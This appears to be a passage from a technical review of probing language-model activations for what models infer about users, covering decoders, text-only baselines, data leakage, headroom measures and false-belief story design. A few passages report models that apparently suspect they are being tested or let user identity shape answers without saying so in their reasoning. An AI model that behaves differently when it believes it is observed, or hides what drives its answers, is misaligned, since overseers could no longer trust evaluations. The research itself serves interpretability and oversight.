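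A second language model, GPT-4.1-mini, reads each answer and picks the value that the first model seems to have assumed, or "none of the above". The researchers repeat this with the options in different orders and average the probabilities that GPT-4.1-mini gives each option. The revealed belief is the value with the highest average.

The researchers studied the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. For training data, they defined 80 categories of attribute, each with 3 to 20 values, and paired system prompts (instructions placed before a chat) with user questions. In one example, the system prompt describes someone who exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat per day.

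Choi and colleagues kept a pair only if it met two conditions. The revealed belief had to match the intended value a, and the system prompt had to raise its probability above the model's default:

p(a) > p₀(a) + 0.01

Here p₀(a) is the probability without the system prompt. They added this condition because models have strong defaults, such as assuming that a user is American. About 20% of pairs passed for the smaller model (78,964 of 399,232) and about 26% for the larger one (109,514 of 421,632).

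The researchers trained a single decoder rather than a separate probe for each attribute. The decoder is a copy of the language model that receives activations and answers questions about them in ordinary English, such as what the model thinks the user's nationality is. It received activations only from the user's question so that it could not simply read the system prompt, though attention can still carry traces of the prompt's wording into those later tokens. The researchers trained the main version on 74 categories and held out six, including gender, age group and marital status, to test whether it could answer questions about attributes absent from its training.

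They then tested the decoder in two ways. The consistency test measures how often the decoder's answer Â(h) equals the revealed belief R(x), where h is the model's activations on conversation x. The control test changes the activations until the decoder gives a new answer, then checks whether the model's behavior changes to match that answer.

### Results on real and invented users

The most informative consistency test used PRISM, a collection of real chats whose participants also filled in a survey about themselves. People reveal much less about themselves in such chats, and the follow-up requests swayed the model. For example, when asked to write a story about the user, Llama almost always made the main character a woman. The researchers found only two requests that worked, one for a Wikipedia infobox about the user and one for an obituary, and these worked only for gender and only in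 the smaller model. They kept a chat if the responses to both requests implied the same gender, whether or not it matched the user's.

On these chats, the decoder matched the users' stated gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on the users' true gender did. The advantage over asking is modest, and the decoder is still far from reliable. But the results suggest that the choice of labels matters, and the usual practice is to train on true labels.

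The 73% might also arise because the decoder makes its own inference from traces of the input, an explanation Goldstein and Levinstein raised for Othello probes. The decoder starts as a copy of the model and presumably shares its stereotypes, so its guesses would agree with the model more often than with the truth even if the model had formed no estimate of the user's gender before the infobox request.

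The control tests help with this objection. Choi and colleagues used invented first-person descriptions, such as one from a user who can't start the day without kimchi stew. They adjusted the model's activations in 20 small steps to change the decoder's answer, for example from Switzerland to Lebanon. With a decoder that read every layer, the model's own behavior usually changed too. With one that read a single middle layer, the decoder's answer still changed, but the model's behavior changed much less. The two decoders were about equally accurate, so a decoder's accuracy did not show that it had found activations the model depends on.

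The researchers also edited individual neurons, after tracing which ones led the model to write a particular country in the infobox. They found 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. Strengthening a country's neurons made the model more likely to name that country, and the decoder's answers changed to match, although it had not been trained on such edits. Since the user's words stayed the same, the decoder was not just inferring the country from them. It may still have been detecting anything related to Korea, whether or not it concerned the user. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) similarly traces how a message about lifting heavy weights at the gym leads to the gender in an infobox, but leaves most of that circuit for later work.

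### What filtering does to the conclusion

Most of Choi and colleagues' invented data contains only cases where the model's revealed belief matches the intended value, so a decoder that tracks the truth scores exactly as well as one that tracks the model's assumptions. The exception is PRISM, which the researchers filtered for agreement between the two requests without requiring the answer to be true. The evidence that the decoder tracks the model's assumptions therefore comes mainly from one attribute in one model.

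Filtering also limits how far the scores generalize. Suppose 20% of pairs pass a filter and a decoder is correct on 90% of those. It then has confirmed correct readings for only 18% of the original pairs. In the pairs that fail the filter, the model may have assumed nothing, assumed something else, or assumed the right thing without showing it. High accuracy on the filtered data shows that a decoder can read an assumption when the model has a clear one. It doesn't measure how often models form clear assumptions, which could be rare in ordinary chats.

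The researchers also trained a decoder on unfiltered data. It was generally no better than the original at reading the model, and often worse, but its control results were almost identical. Filtering removes both badly written and mismatched examples, so it is unclear which removal improved the reading. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reuses the filtered data to train another decoder and describes the data's labels as noisy.

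### Inferring demographics from indirect cues

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti trained their probes on users who openly disclosed an attribute, then applied them to users who did not. When users gave only a first name, the probe for Magistral, a French model, predicted the gender associated with that name in US census records with an AUC of 0.989. When users mentioned only their job, the probes' gender scores in the three larger models correlated with the actual share of women in that job (0.79 to 0.87). The wealth scores correlated less strongly with actual wages (0.40 to 0.70).

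These cues also affected recommendations. The researchers put a user's sport into GPT-5's instructions, as if the model remembered it from an earlier chat, and asked which of two jobs would suit the user. GPT-5 chose the stereotypically male job 82.7% of the time when the sport was associated with men, and 62.5% of the time when it was associated with women. When users asked for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", GPT-5 declined to choose over 98% of the time.

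It is less clear that the probes detect a property of the user. In a talk, Viegas (2024), who had worked with Chen and colleagues on similar user probes, gave the example of a user who writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" A probe for wealth classifies this user as wealthy, but it may be detecting an attribute of the word "Rolls-Royce". The same could be true when a probe classifies a nurse as a woman. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured the share of women among people in each job in a sample of the training text of OLMo, an open model. This share correlated at 0.795 with the probe's score for the job. The correlation would appear whether the model estimates its users' gender or only links "nurse" with women. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's messages about neighbors rule out the simplest word-matching, but only for open disclosures. A comparable test for jobs would compare "I'm a nurse" with "my neighbor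 is a nurse".

### Real conversations

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used participants' self-reports as labels for 8,011 PRISM chats and 26,521 chats from a second collection. They trained linear probes on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The probes usually beat guessing in some of the later layers, but their best F1 scores were only about 0.40 with all the groups in the data and about 0.70 with two groups of equal size.

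They also asked a much stronger model, Kimi K2.6, to guess seven attributes from each PRISM chat, with its reasoning mode switched off. Kimi was more accurate than always guessing the largest group on only two attributes, gender (58.6% against 49.8%) and English proficiency (70.4% against 58.9%). Its accuracy on gender is close to the 61% of Choi and colleagues' decoder, though the two used different selections of chats. If a model this strong does so badly, the chats may contain little information about gender, which would limit the accuracy of any probe. But Kimi also named the largest groups too often, so a better reader might still be more accurate.

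Neplenbroek and colleagues then tested whether demographics explain the advice people get. They added questions about salary, law, medicine, benefits and politics to the end of each chat. Where salary recommendations differed significantly between groups, the most distinct groups were $360 apart on average, while individual chats could differ by up to $20,000. The topic of the chat predicted the recommended salary much better than demographics did. Recommended salaries were higher after chats about luxury travel and lower after chats about job searches. With Gemma, two users who had discussed different topics received recommendations about $1,680 apart, whether or not they belonged to the same group. For users who had discussed the same topic, the gap was about $1,500.

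Topic can also be a proxy for demographics, because different groups talk about different things. In PRISM, younger users discussed job searches more often, which partly explains why they received slightly lower salary recommendations. A probe could therefore predict age by detecting conversations about job searches.

Neplenbroek and colleagues conclude that demographic inference is unlikely to be the main cause of the differences in advice. Their evidence is strong for users' actual demographics, but it doesn't show what the models assume about users. If a model wrongly infers that many people who ask about luxury hotels are rich, and recommends higher salaries to them, this analysis would attribute the difference to topic. Probes trained on true labels would miss the assumption too. Revealed beliefs could help distinguish the effect of topic from that of assumed demographics, but Choi and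 colleagues found no neutral follow-up questions for any attribute in PRISM except gender.

Holmov and colleagues avoid this obstacle by asking the model directly. After each of about 58,000 chats and adversarial prompts, the model answers multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user. The researchers then train two small linear maps. One compresses the model's activations into 128 numbers, and the other writes those numbers into a copy of the model that was not given the chat. Training adjusts the maps until the copy gives the same answers as the original. The copy receives information about the user only through the 128 numbers.

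In Llama 3.1 8B, steering with these numbers changed the model's answer about the target attribute 78% of the time, compared with 21% for steering with the ordinary activations and 13% for a random direction. Steering with these numbers also changed answers about other attributes 37% of the time, so its effect was only partly specific to the target.

This method needs no survey and works on natural conversations, but its labels are the model's own answers to questions. When the researchers changed the wording and the order of the options, an average of between 22% and 28% of the answers disagreed with the majority answer. A model's answers may also differ from its behavior. GPT-5 declined to base career advice on gender and then gave different advice for different sports. In Choi and colleagues' study, the larger Llama identified the gender of PRISM users only 6% of the time on multiple-choice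 questions, far below chance, probably because it had learned to avoid the question. The decoder identified it 47% of the time.

### Whether behavior is the better standard

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that research on beliefs and desires in language models should begin with behavior in many different settings. Their main objection to probes is that they are too coarse to distinguish belief from acceptance. Accepting a claim means treating it as a good enough basis for action, without necessarily believing it. For example, an assistant might treat a user as a possible child, to be careful, even though most of the evidence suggests an adult. A probe trained on cautious replies could output "child" whether the model believes the user is a child or only accepts it. Philosophers distinguish the two by varying the evidence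 and the stakes, since belief should follow the evidence, while acceptance can also change with the stakes.

This is a good argument against relying on one probe and one dataset, but a weaker one against probes in general, because researchers could vary the stakes and the evidence and read the activations each time. Friedman and Duede don't rule this out, but they expect internal methods to remain a smaller part of the research.

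Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offer a precise behavioral test. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For every case they asked 16 questions. Some asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet at given odds. If the model has a single degree of belief z about the case, that one number should predict all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision they assume

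logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(z), where logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z))

The value of β determines how sharply the decision depends on the belief. For example, if a model should say "yes" when its belief is above one third, β = 1 with α = ln 2 and β = 4 with α = 4 ln 2 both give that threshold. At a belief of one half, the probability of "yes" is 2/3 with the first pair and 16/17 with the second.

Smolin and Wilder estimate z from some of a model's answers and use it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the estimate ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. It was considerably less accurate for weaker models, which often changed their decisions when an equivalent question was framed as a bet. Allowing a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. The result is good evidence that strong models behave as if they have a degree of belief. It does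 not show whether they compute z once and reuse it or reach compatible answers through separate computations. Smolin and Wilder present their test as a counterpart to work on activations.

They also found that a single stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive power of z in the best models. A probe therefore seems to add little for a variable like a patient's risk of kidney disease, where there is no obvious reason for a model's stated estimate to differ from its internal one. A probe may add more for a user's gender, because developers often train models not to guess it.

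### Whether activations hold more than the model says

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) compared how well activations and outputs distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones in models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They averaged the difference between a model's activations on correct and incorrect answers to fifty questions. The resulting direction had an AUC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the probabilities the model gave the answers. Some of this advantage comes from the labels on the fifty questions, which the probabilities did not use. In two of the models, the direction for factual questions was nearly unrelated to the direction for questions about common misconceptions, so there was no general direction for correctness.

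The evidence that models use information about users without mentioning it is mostly behavioral. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the names and email addresses of 280 real or invented users. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 was 5 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would. Across the main experiments, the visible reasoning mentioned the user's identity in only 0.84% of trials, although the researchers could see only summaries of that reasoning. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) reports a related result for Llama 3.3 70B, whose answers changed with cues about the user's identity even though its internal knowledge was comparable.

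Asking the model to explain itself doesn't close this gap. As Transformer Circuits Thread's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* points out, conversation alone can't distinguish an accurate report of the model's state from an invented one. Looking inside the model also lets researchers read activations before it answers, and edit them to test whether an estimate of gender is why it treats boxers and dancers differently.

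Methods that read a model's activations still need something to be checked against. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. The descriptions sometimes mention a user's gender or occupation when the context implies it, but they also contain false claims about the text. The researchers wanted to know whether Claude suspected it was being tested. Because nobody can observe that suspicion directly, they rewrote test transcripts to look more realistic. The descriptions then mentioned testing less often, as they should if Claude's suspicion had fallen. A researcher studying anxiety could do the same with pairs of messages that differ in how worried the user should seem, even without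 a trustworthy label for any single message.

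## Training a probe and comparing it with the text alone

A probe trained on labeled texts often scores high even if the model has inferred nothing about the person. To interpret the score, a researcher has to compare it with the scores of simpler predictors on the same labels.

### The procedure

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, follow a careful version of the usual procedure, although their variable isn't psychological. They asked whether models represent what a user's request requires. A request may or may not need outside information, further processing such as arithmetic, or an action such as booking a flight. The same steps would work for a user's anxiety:

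1. Divide the texts into training, validation and test sets, and keep related texts in the same set.
2. Record the activations at each layer, at one or more token positions.
3. Fit a regularized linear probe to the training set, and use the validation set to choose the layer and position.
4. Score the chosen probe on the test set, then on texts from another source.
5. Train a text-only baseline on the same training set and score it on the same test texts.

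Regularization matters because activations have so many entries. Choo and colleagues had 1,600 training requests, while each layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 numbers per token. With more numbers than texts, a linear probe can nearly always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Choo and colleagues therefore minimized

Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b))) + λ‖w‖²

where xᵢ is the activations on text i, yᵢ is its label (1 or −1), w is the probe's direction and b sets its threshold. The first part shrinks as more texts fall clearly on the correct side of the threshold. The second part penalizes large weights, which discourages the probe from relying on quirks of a few texts.

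The token position matters because the activations at each token can reflect only that token and the ones before it. Choo and colleagues read the activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model can draw on the whole request. Another option is to add an unfinished sentence about the variable and read the activations at its last token. But the added sentence may lead the model to estimate the variable when it would not have done so in an ordinary chat.

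When a probe is tested at dozens of layers, it may do well at one of them by luck. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) tested a probe on 170 claims that a model had either copied from a source or changed to fit what it remembered. The probe's AUC was 0.53 at layer 22 and 0.98 at layer 28. But random directions at layer 28 scored from 0.09 to 0.91, probably because small sets of similar texts are easy to separate. After correction for the 21 layers tried, only layer 28 did better than random directions, and only for two of the three ways of drawing them. Held-out accuracy on the probe's original data was highest at layer 20, where the AUC on the new claims was 0.63. Choosing a layer on separate data keeps researchers from picking whichever one scores best on the test, but it doesn't guarantee that the probe will transfer to new data.

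### Keeping related texts together

A researcher might write "I can't sleep because of my ___" and fill the blank with "exam", "interview" and "surgery". If two versions go into the training set and the third into the test set, the probe can succeed by recognizing the sentence, so all three should go into the same set.

Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, found this problem in a set of 262,276 Reddit posts, many of them altered copies of other posts. When they split the posts at random, 50.2% of the test posts shared an original with a training post. A search for similar wording missed many of these pairs. They also cite a study by Hammad and Rababah in which F1 fell from about 0.96 to 0.67 after the researchers split the data by original post and stopped duplicating examples before the split.

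A bad split between training and test data can also lower a probe's score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* used pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels. Accuracy at one layer was 24%, far below chance, when one member of a pair was in the training set and the other in the test set, but 56% when pairs stayed together. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) describes a suitable design for demographic probes, which keeps pairs such as "man" and "woman" together and never uses the same sentence context for both training and testing.

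Texts by the same author also belong in the same set, either training or test, since a probe can learn a person's style. According to *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026), earlier research found that putting an author's texts in both sets inflated scores on authorship tasks by 5 to 10 percentage points. In a test on new authors in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), a probe estimated the ages of 300 synthetic authors with an average error of 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for guessing the median age. The probe therefore generalizes across authors, but the median is a weak baseline because word choice alone might also reveal age.

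Sometimes a stricter split barely changes the results. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tested probes for errors in reasoning and found that keeping all versions of a problem on the same side of the split changed the AUC by at most 0.003 in each of five models. Memorized problems therefore do not explain the high scores.

Testing a probe on held-out examples from the same dataset can't reveal whether it relies on a cue that runs through the whole dataset. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examines probes meant to detect whether a model is taking a test or talking to an ordinary user. Such probes easily reach almost 100% accuracy because test questions have a recognizable format. The researchers therefore also tested the probes on data in which the format no longer predicted the label.

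### Three baselines and what they rule out

A probe might learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, test for this with random labels. Their real task was to label words with 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can solve this task only by recognizing words and memorizing their tags.

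A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. The extra layer therefore made the probe much better at memorizing but barely improved its accuracy on the real task. This is one reason to prefer linear probes, although they can also miss information that is there, as with the black and white discs in Othello.

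For a property of a whole text, the random labels must be assigned according to some other feature that the probe could memorize. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns them by position in a chain of reasoning. A researcher studying anxiety could assign them by story template.

Pimentel and colleagues object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that control tasks are not much like natural language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same tag every time. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact selectivity, though a difference as large as 26.0 versus 4.5 is still informative. For research on people, a more important limit is that control tasks only test how well the probe can memorize. If every anxious user writes "I'm anxious", a highly selective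 probe can still succeed by detecting the word "anxious".

A second baseline comes from probing an untrained network. Even random weights preserve much of the information in the input, so this baseline shows how well a probe can score when the model has learned nothing. In the Othello experiments, nonlinear probes did far worse on the untrained network than on the trained one. But probes might score higher on a trained language model just because it represents "scared" and "terrified" similarly, which requires knowledge of vocabulary but not an estimate of anyone's fear.

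Text-only baselines directly test how well the words in a prompt predict the label. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a typical one. The researchers count the words in each prompt, give rarer words more weight, and train the same kind of classifier as the probe on these counts. They also try short character sequences and prompt length, then compare the probe with the best of these predictors. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) states the rule that a probe is evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a text classifier and always guessing the most common label.

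The comparison is useful only if the text baseline works properly. In *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026), a probe identified the nationality in a model's assigned persona 96.8% of the time, compared with 37.1% for a text baseline. The baseline did worse than guessing, since training with shuffled labels gave 49.9%. It had probably learned cues that reversed in the held-out texts, so its score is weak evidence of how much a better text classifier could have learned.

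Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's can also be misleading. Suppose half of 100 messages come from anxious users. In 80 messages the wording reveals whether the user is anxious, and in the other 20 only the situation does. If the activations retain the information about those 20 situations but not the wording, a probe gets those 20 messages right and half of the other 80 by chance, for an expected score of 60%. A text baseline gets the 80 right and half of the other 20 by chance, for an expected score of 90%. The probe looks useless because it scores 30 points lower, although combining the two would give 100%.

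Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the baseline's features to both predictors. With B for those features, h for the activations and 0 for a list of zeros, they calculate

score from (B, h) − score from (B, 0)

In the imaginary messages, the activations add 100 − 90 = 10 percentage points by this measure. Hewitt and colleagues used it to separate information about a word's part of speech in context from what the word alone reveals. In the language model RoBERTa, this contextual information lasted into deeper layers than simple subtraction had suggested.

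### Reading a user's age, gender, education and wealth

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test for a user model in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They probed the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-Chat, an open model from Meta, for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They lacked a suitable set of real chats with labeled users, so they prompted GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat to write 13,900 conversations, each reflecting a specified attribute of an imaginary user.

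For their reading probes, Chen and colleagues added the start of a sentence after the user's last message, such as "I think the age of this user is", and read the model's activations at its last token. These probes were 94% to 98% accurate. Their control probes, which read the activations at the end of the user's message with nothing added, were 91% to 96% accurate. These figures come from the best layer on the validation data, so they may be slightly too high. Chen and colleagues point out that accuracy generally increased in later layers, which suggests that the probes were not just picking up the raw text.

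They also built a chat interface that displayed the probes' estimates and tested it with 19 people. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Guessing "adult", "female" and "college" for everyone would have been right at least 82% of the time, because at least 17 of the 19 were adults under 35, 11 were women, and all had college degrees.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

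Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, reanalyzed this study and three other well-known probing studies in October 2026. Garg compares each probe with two reference points. The floor is the best score that a predictor could reach from some restricted information, such as word counts. The ceiling is the best score that any reader could reach, as in the café example. The headroom is the gap between them, and a probe's normalized score is the share of that gap it recovers:

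U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

U is 0 for a probe that only matches the floor and 1 for one that reaches the ceiling. For numerical variables, Garg measures scores as R², the share of variance explained. Suppose fear ratings for a set of messages have a variance of 4. If the average variance among messages with the same word counts is 3, the floor is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. If the ratings still have a variance of 1 given the full text, the ceiling is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. A probe with an R² of 0.6 then has a U of 0.35/0.5 = 0.7. If the floor were 0.55 instead, the same probe would have a U of 0.05/0.2 = 0.25.

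For Chen and colleagues' conversations, Garg trained classifiers on counts of words, word pairs and short character sequences, without using a language model.

| Attribute | Text alone | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The reading probes' scores all lie within the statistical uncertainty of the text baseline, and the control probes score slightly below it. Because the baseline leaves so little room for improvement, U becomes unstable. Garg calculates a U of 0.27 for the gender reading probe and −0.24 for the education reading probe, although the probes differ from their text baselines by only one or two percentage points. Garg therefore relies on the raw scores here.

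The probes' high accuracy doesn't show whether Llama-2-Chat has a user model. A classifier that only counts words is just as accurate, and even a model that inferred every user's age perfectly could hardly have scored higher on these conversations, because their writers were told to make the age apparent. When Garg trained the text classifiers on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested them on Llama-2-Chat's, their accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so they had partly learned GPT-3.5's style. Testing the probes in the same way would be fairer, but neither study reports those results.

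### Why the steering results need separate judgment

Chen and colleagues also used the probes' directions to steer the model. They asked 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and generated two answers to each while steering towards opposite values. GPT-4 then tried to match each answer to the value the model had been steered towards. It succeeded for 93% to 100% of questions with the control probes and 80% to 93% with the reading probes, compared with 50% by chance. In one case, the model mentioned both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii before steering, but claimed that there were no direct flights when steered towards low socioeconomic status.

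Garg's reanalysis doesn't explain these results, because a text classifier can predict a user's wealth but provides no direction to add to the activations. A probe's accuracy is also a poor predictor of how well it steers the model. The control probes steered the model better than the reading probes did, even though they were less accurate than both the reading probes and word counts.

Successful steering doesn't show that the probes were reading a user model, because a direction for luxury in general could make the model suggest more expensive options without representing anything about the user. A stronger hint comes from a male participant in the interface study who kept getting suggestions for dresses while the interface displayed his gender as female. The probe's estimate was wrong but matched how the model treated him. Chen and colleagues observed this several times, though they don't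 report how often.

### Where probes beat the text

In Othello, the ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. For the floor, Garg used a predictor that knows who placed a disc on each square and when, but never flips any discs. It was right about 80% of the time. A linear probe for black, white and empty was right 74% of the time, so

U = (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30

A negative U means that this probe predicts the board less well than a list of who placed each disc does. The activations may still contain information about the board. When Garg limited the floor to linear predictors too, U was −0.07. Conditional probing led to the same conclusion, since adding the activations to the placement information lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points.

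For the relative coding (mine, yours or empty), the floor was 0.81 and a linear probe scored 0.986, so U was about 0.92. Adding the activations raised accuracy by 18 percentage points. The probe therefore recovers most of the information that can only be obtained by working out the flips.

These values depend on what the floor includes. With a floor that uses only the move number and the square's position, the linear probe for black and white has a U of 0.33 instead of −0.30. Garg recommends choosing the floor before looking at the probe's scores, or reporting several floors, each with more information than the last.

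Garg's results for truth are more encouraging for probes. Marks and Tegmark had reported in 2023 that a single direction separates true statements from false ones. Some of their datasets compare numbers, as in "Fifty is larger than thirty", and a text classifier reached 97% to 99% on these, so a probe's high score within such a dataset is weak evidence that the model represents truth. But when Garg trained the text classifier on the number comparisons and tested it on Spanish–English translations, it was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. The published probes were 97% accurate on the same transfer, for a U of 0.94. Knowing which number words appear in true comparisons doesn't help judge a translation, so the probes must have used something else in the activations.

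Some transfers failed. A text classifier trained on "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong, because each cue now indicated the opposite answer. The published probe for a 13-billion-parameter model was right only 7% of the time here, so it had apparently learned much the same cues. The probe for a 70-billion-parameter model was right 55% of the time. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) also reports that truth probes do not transfer consistently when the prompt asks whether the statement is correct, so a direction that works across topics may still depend on the instructions.

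### Two ways to run out of headroom

A probe can't show that a model inferred something if the floor and the ceiling are nearly the same. Garg identifies two ways this happens.

One problem is that the target may hardly depend on the hidden variable. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model infers people's temperaments, and tests this by probing for how frightened they are. If all the messages are about break-ins, nearly everyone is terrified, whatever their temperament. The situation alone predicts their fear, so a baseline that uses only the text already scores about as high as any probe could. Messages about a job interview would work better, because calm and anxious people react to interviews differently.

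The text may also reveal too little about the hidden variable. How nervous someone feels about seeing a dentist may depend heavily on temperament, but a one-line question about opening hours gives no sign of it. The ceiling is then no higher than the floor. The café stories also leave no headroom, because a predictor that only looks for the name of the café the person visited already reaches the ceiling of 75%.

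Low headroom can also make a good representation look bad. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several imaginary scientific studies, which required them to infer how much the true effects differed between studies. When Garg switched to noisier studies, the R² of a probe for a key quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. U therefore went from 0.78 to 0.82, which means the network was recovering about the same share of the available information as before.

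Garg could calculate the ceiling exactly because the studies were simulated. For the probes on language models, Garg sets the ceiling to 1, which makes U too low if no reader could be right every time, as is likely with real people. A strong model's guesses, such as those Neplenbroek and colleagues collected from Kimi K2.6, give a rough estimate of the ceiling. But a better reader might be right more often, and an estimate that is too low makes U too high.

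### Using misleading cues

Test items whose wording suggests the wrong answer can create headroom for a probe to beat a text-only baseline. Choo and colleagues built 220 such items. In one, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, and the user asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests that the model needs to look up live data, but the answer is already in the request. GPT-5 wrote the items, and Claude Sonnet 5 checked them without seeing the intended labels.

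| Test set | Probes | Text baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 92.5–94.8% | 83.3–86.0% |
| Misleading requests | 58.2–62.3% | 35.9–38.6% |

The scores are the share of requests for which all three labels were correct, so random guessing would score 12.5%. The ranges cover four models and three text baselines, one of which used a separate network that turns sentences into vectors. On the misleading requests, the probes' lead over the best baseline grew from 7–9 percentage points to 20–24. This is good evidence that the activations contain more than the cues these baselines use. But the probes' own scores fell by about a third, so they were also relying partly on misleading cues.

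A set like this for fear would include calm users who use frightening words and frightened users who sound relaxed. A calm user might ask which of three terrifying films is the shortest. A frightened user might write, "Quick question, haha, is it normal for chest pain to spread to your left arm?"

Removing emotion words from the text is a weaker test. For *Whether, Not Which* (2026), Keeman wrote 96 emotional stories without emotion words, along with neutral versions. Probes on six models distinguished emotional stories from neutral ones with an AUC of 1.000, and their AUC for identifying the emotion was 1% to 7% lower than on texts that contained emotion words. The probes could still have relied on words other than explicit emotion words like "furious". A larger set, Keeman's *AIPsy-Affect* (2026), includes a story about a father who finds his daughter's college fund emptied by his brother.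 In the neutral version, the brother has only co-signed the account, and the balance has grown.

Keeman found that VADER, a program that scores texts with a fixed dictionary of positive and negative words, could still partly separate the two kinds of story in this larger set. The emotional stories more often contained words like "died" and "wrong". VADER is also a weak baseline because its dictionary is fixed. A classifier trained on the stories could learn that "withdrawal" tends to appear in the emotional ones, and its score would be the right comparison for a probe with a perfect score.

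Most misleading scores leave a recognizable pattern, and a researcher can often find the cause with one more test.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts score as high as the probe | The wording reveals the label | Test on new wording or misleading cues |
| The score drops after a split by template or author | The probe recognized sentences or writing styles | Keep all related texts in one set |
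| The score is far below chance | Near-copies have opposite labels, or a cue has reversed | Keep pairs together and look for the cue |
| A complex probe beats a linear one | The probe memorizes, or the labels use the wrong coding | Run a control task and try labels relative to the speaker |
| One layer does far better than its neighbors | The researcher tried many layers and one was lucky | Choose the layer on separate data and compare with random directions |
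| An untrained network scores nearly as high | The activations pass the input along | Report the gain from training and add a text-only baseline |
| The probe scores below the text baseline | The activations have lost some of the wording but may add something else | Use conditional probing |
| The probe fails on another source | It learned the format, length or style of the first source | Match these features and train on several sources |
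| The score drops on new data, but U does not | The new texts reveal less about the variable | Use texts that contain more evidence |

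## Writing stories that separate a character's belief from the facts and the wording

Belief is probably the easiest psychological variable to test with misleading cues, because a story's writer can determine what each character believes by deciding what happens and who sees it. If Lena puts her keys in a drawer and has no way of knowing that somebody moved them, she believes they are still in the drawer. Because the correct label follows from the plot, the highest achievable accuracy is close to 100%.

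Some of the characters' beliefs have to be false. People are usually right about where their keys are, so a model could predict where most people will look just from where the keys are. Psychologists have used false-belief stories since the 1980s to study theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people.

### One story in four versions

Lena puts her keys in the drawer and starts washing up. Omar moves the keys to the basket, and Lena sees him do it. Changing "sees" to "does not see" gives another version of this story, and swapping the two places gives two more.

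| Version | Omar moves the keys | Lena sees | Lena believes they are in the | They are in the | Last place mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | drawer to basket | yes | basket | basket | basket |
| 2 | drawer to basket | no | drawer | basket | basket |
| 3 | basket to drawer | yes | drawer | drawer | drawer |
| 4 | basket to drawer | no | basket | drawer | drawer |

Versions 1 and 2 differ only in whether Lena sees the move. A model that always names the real place, or the last place mentioned, gives the same answer to both and gets version 2 wrong. A probe could tell the two apart just by detecting the word "not". Detecting "not" wouldn't separate versions 2 and 4, which both contain the word but differ in Lena's belief. Her belief is the same in versions 1 and 4, though nearly everything else differs, so a direction for her belief should give the same reading on both.

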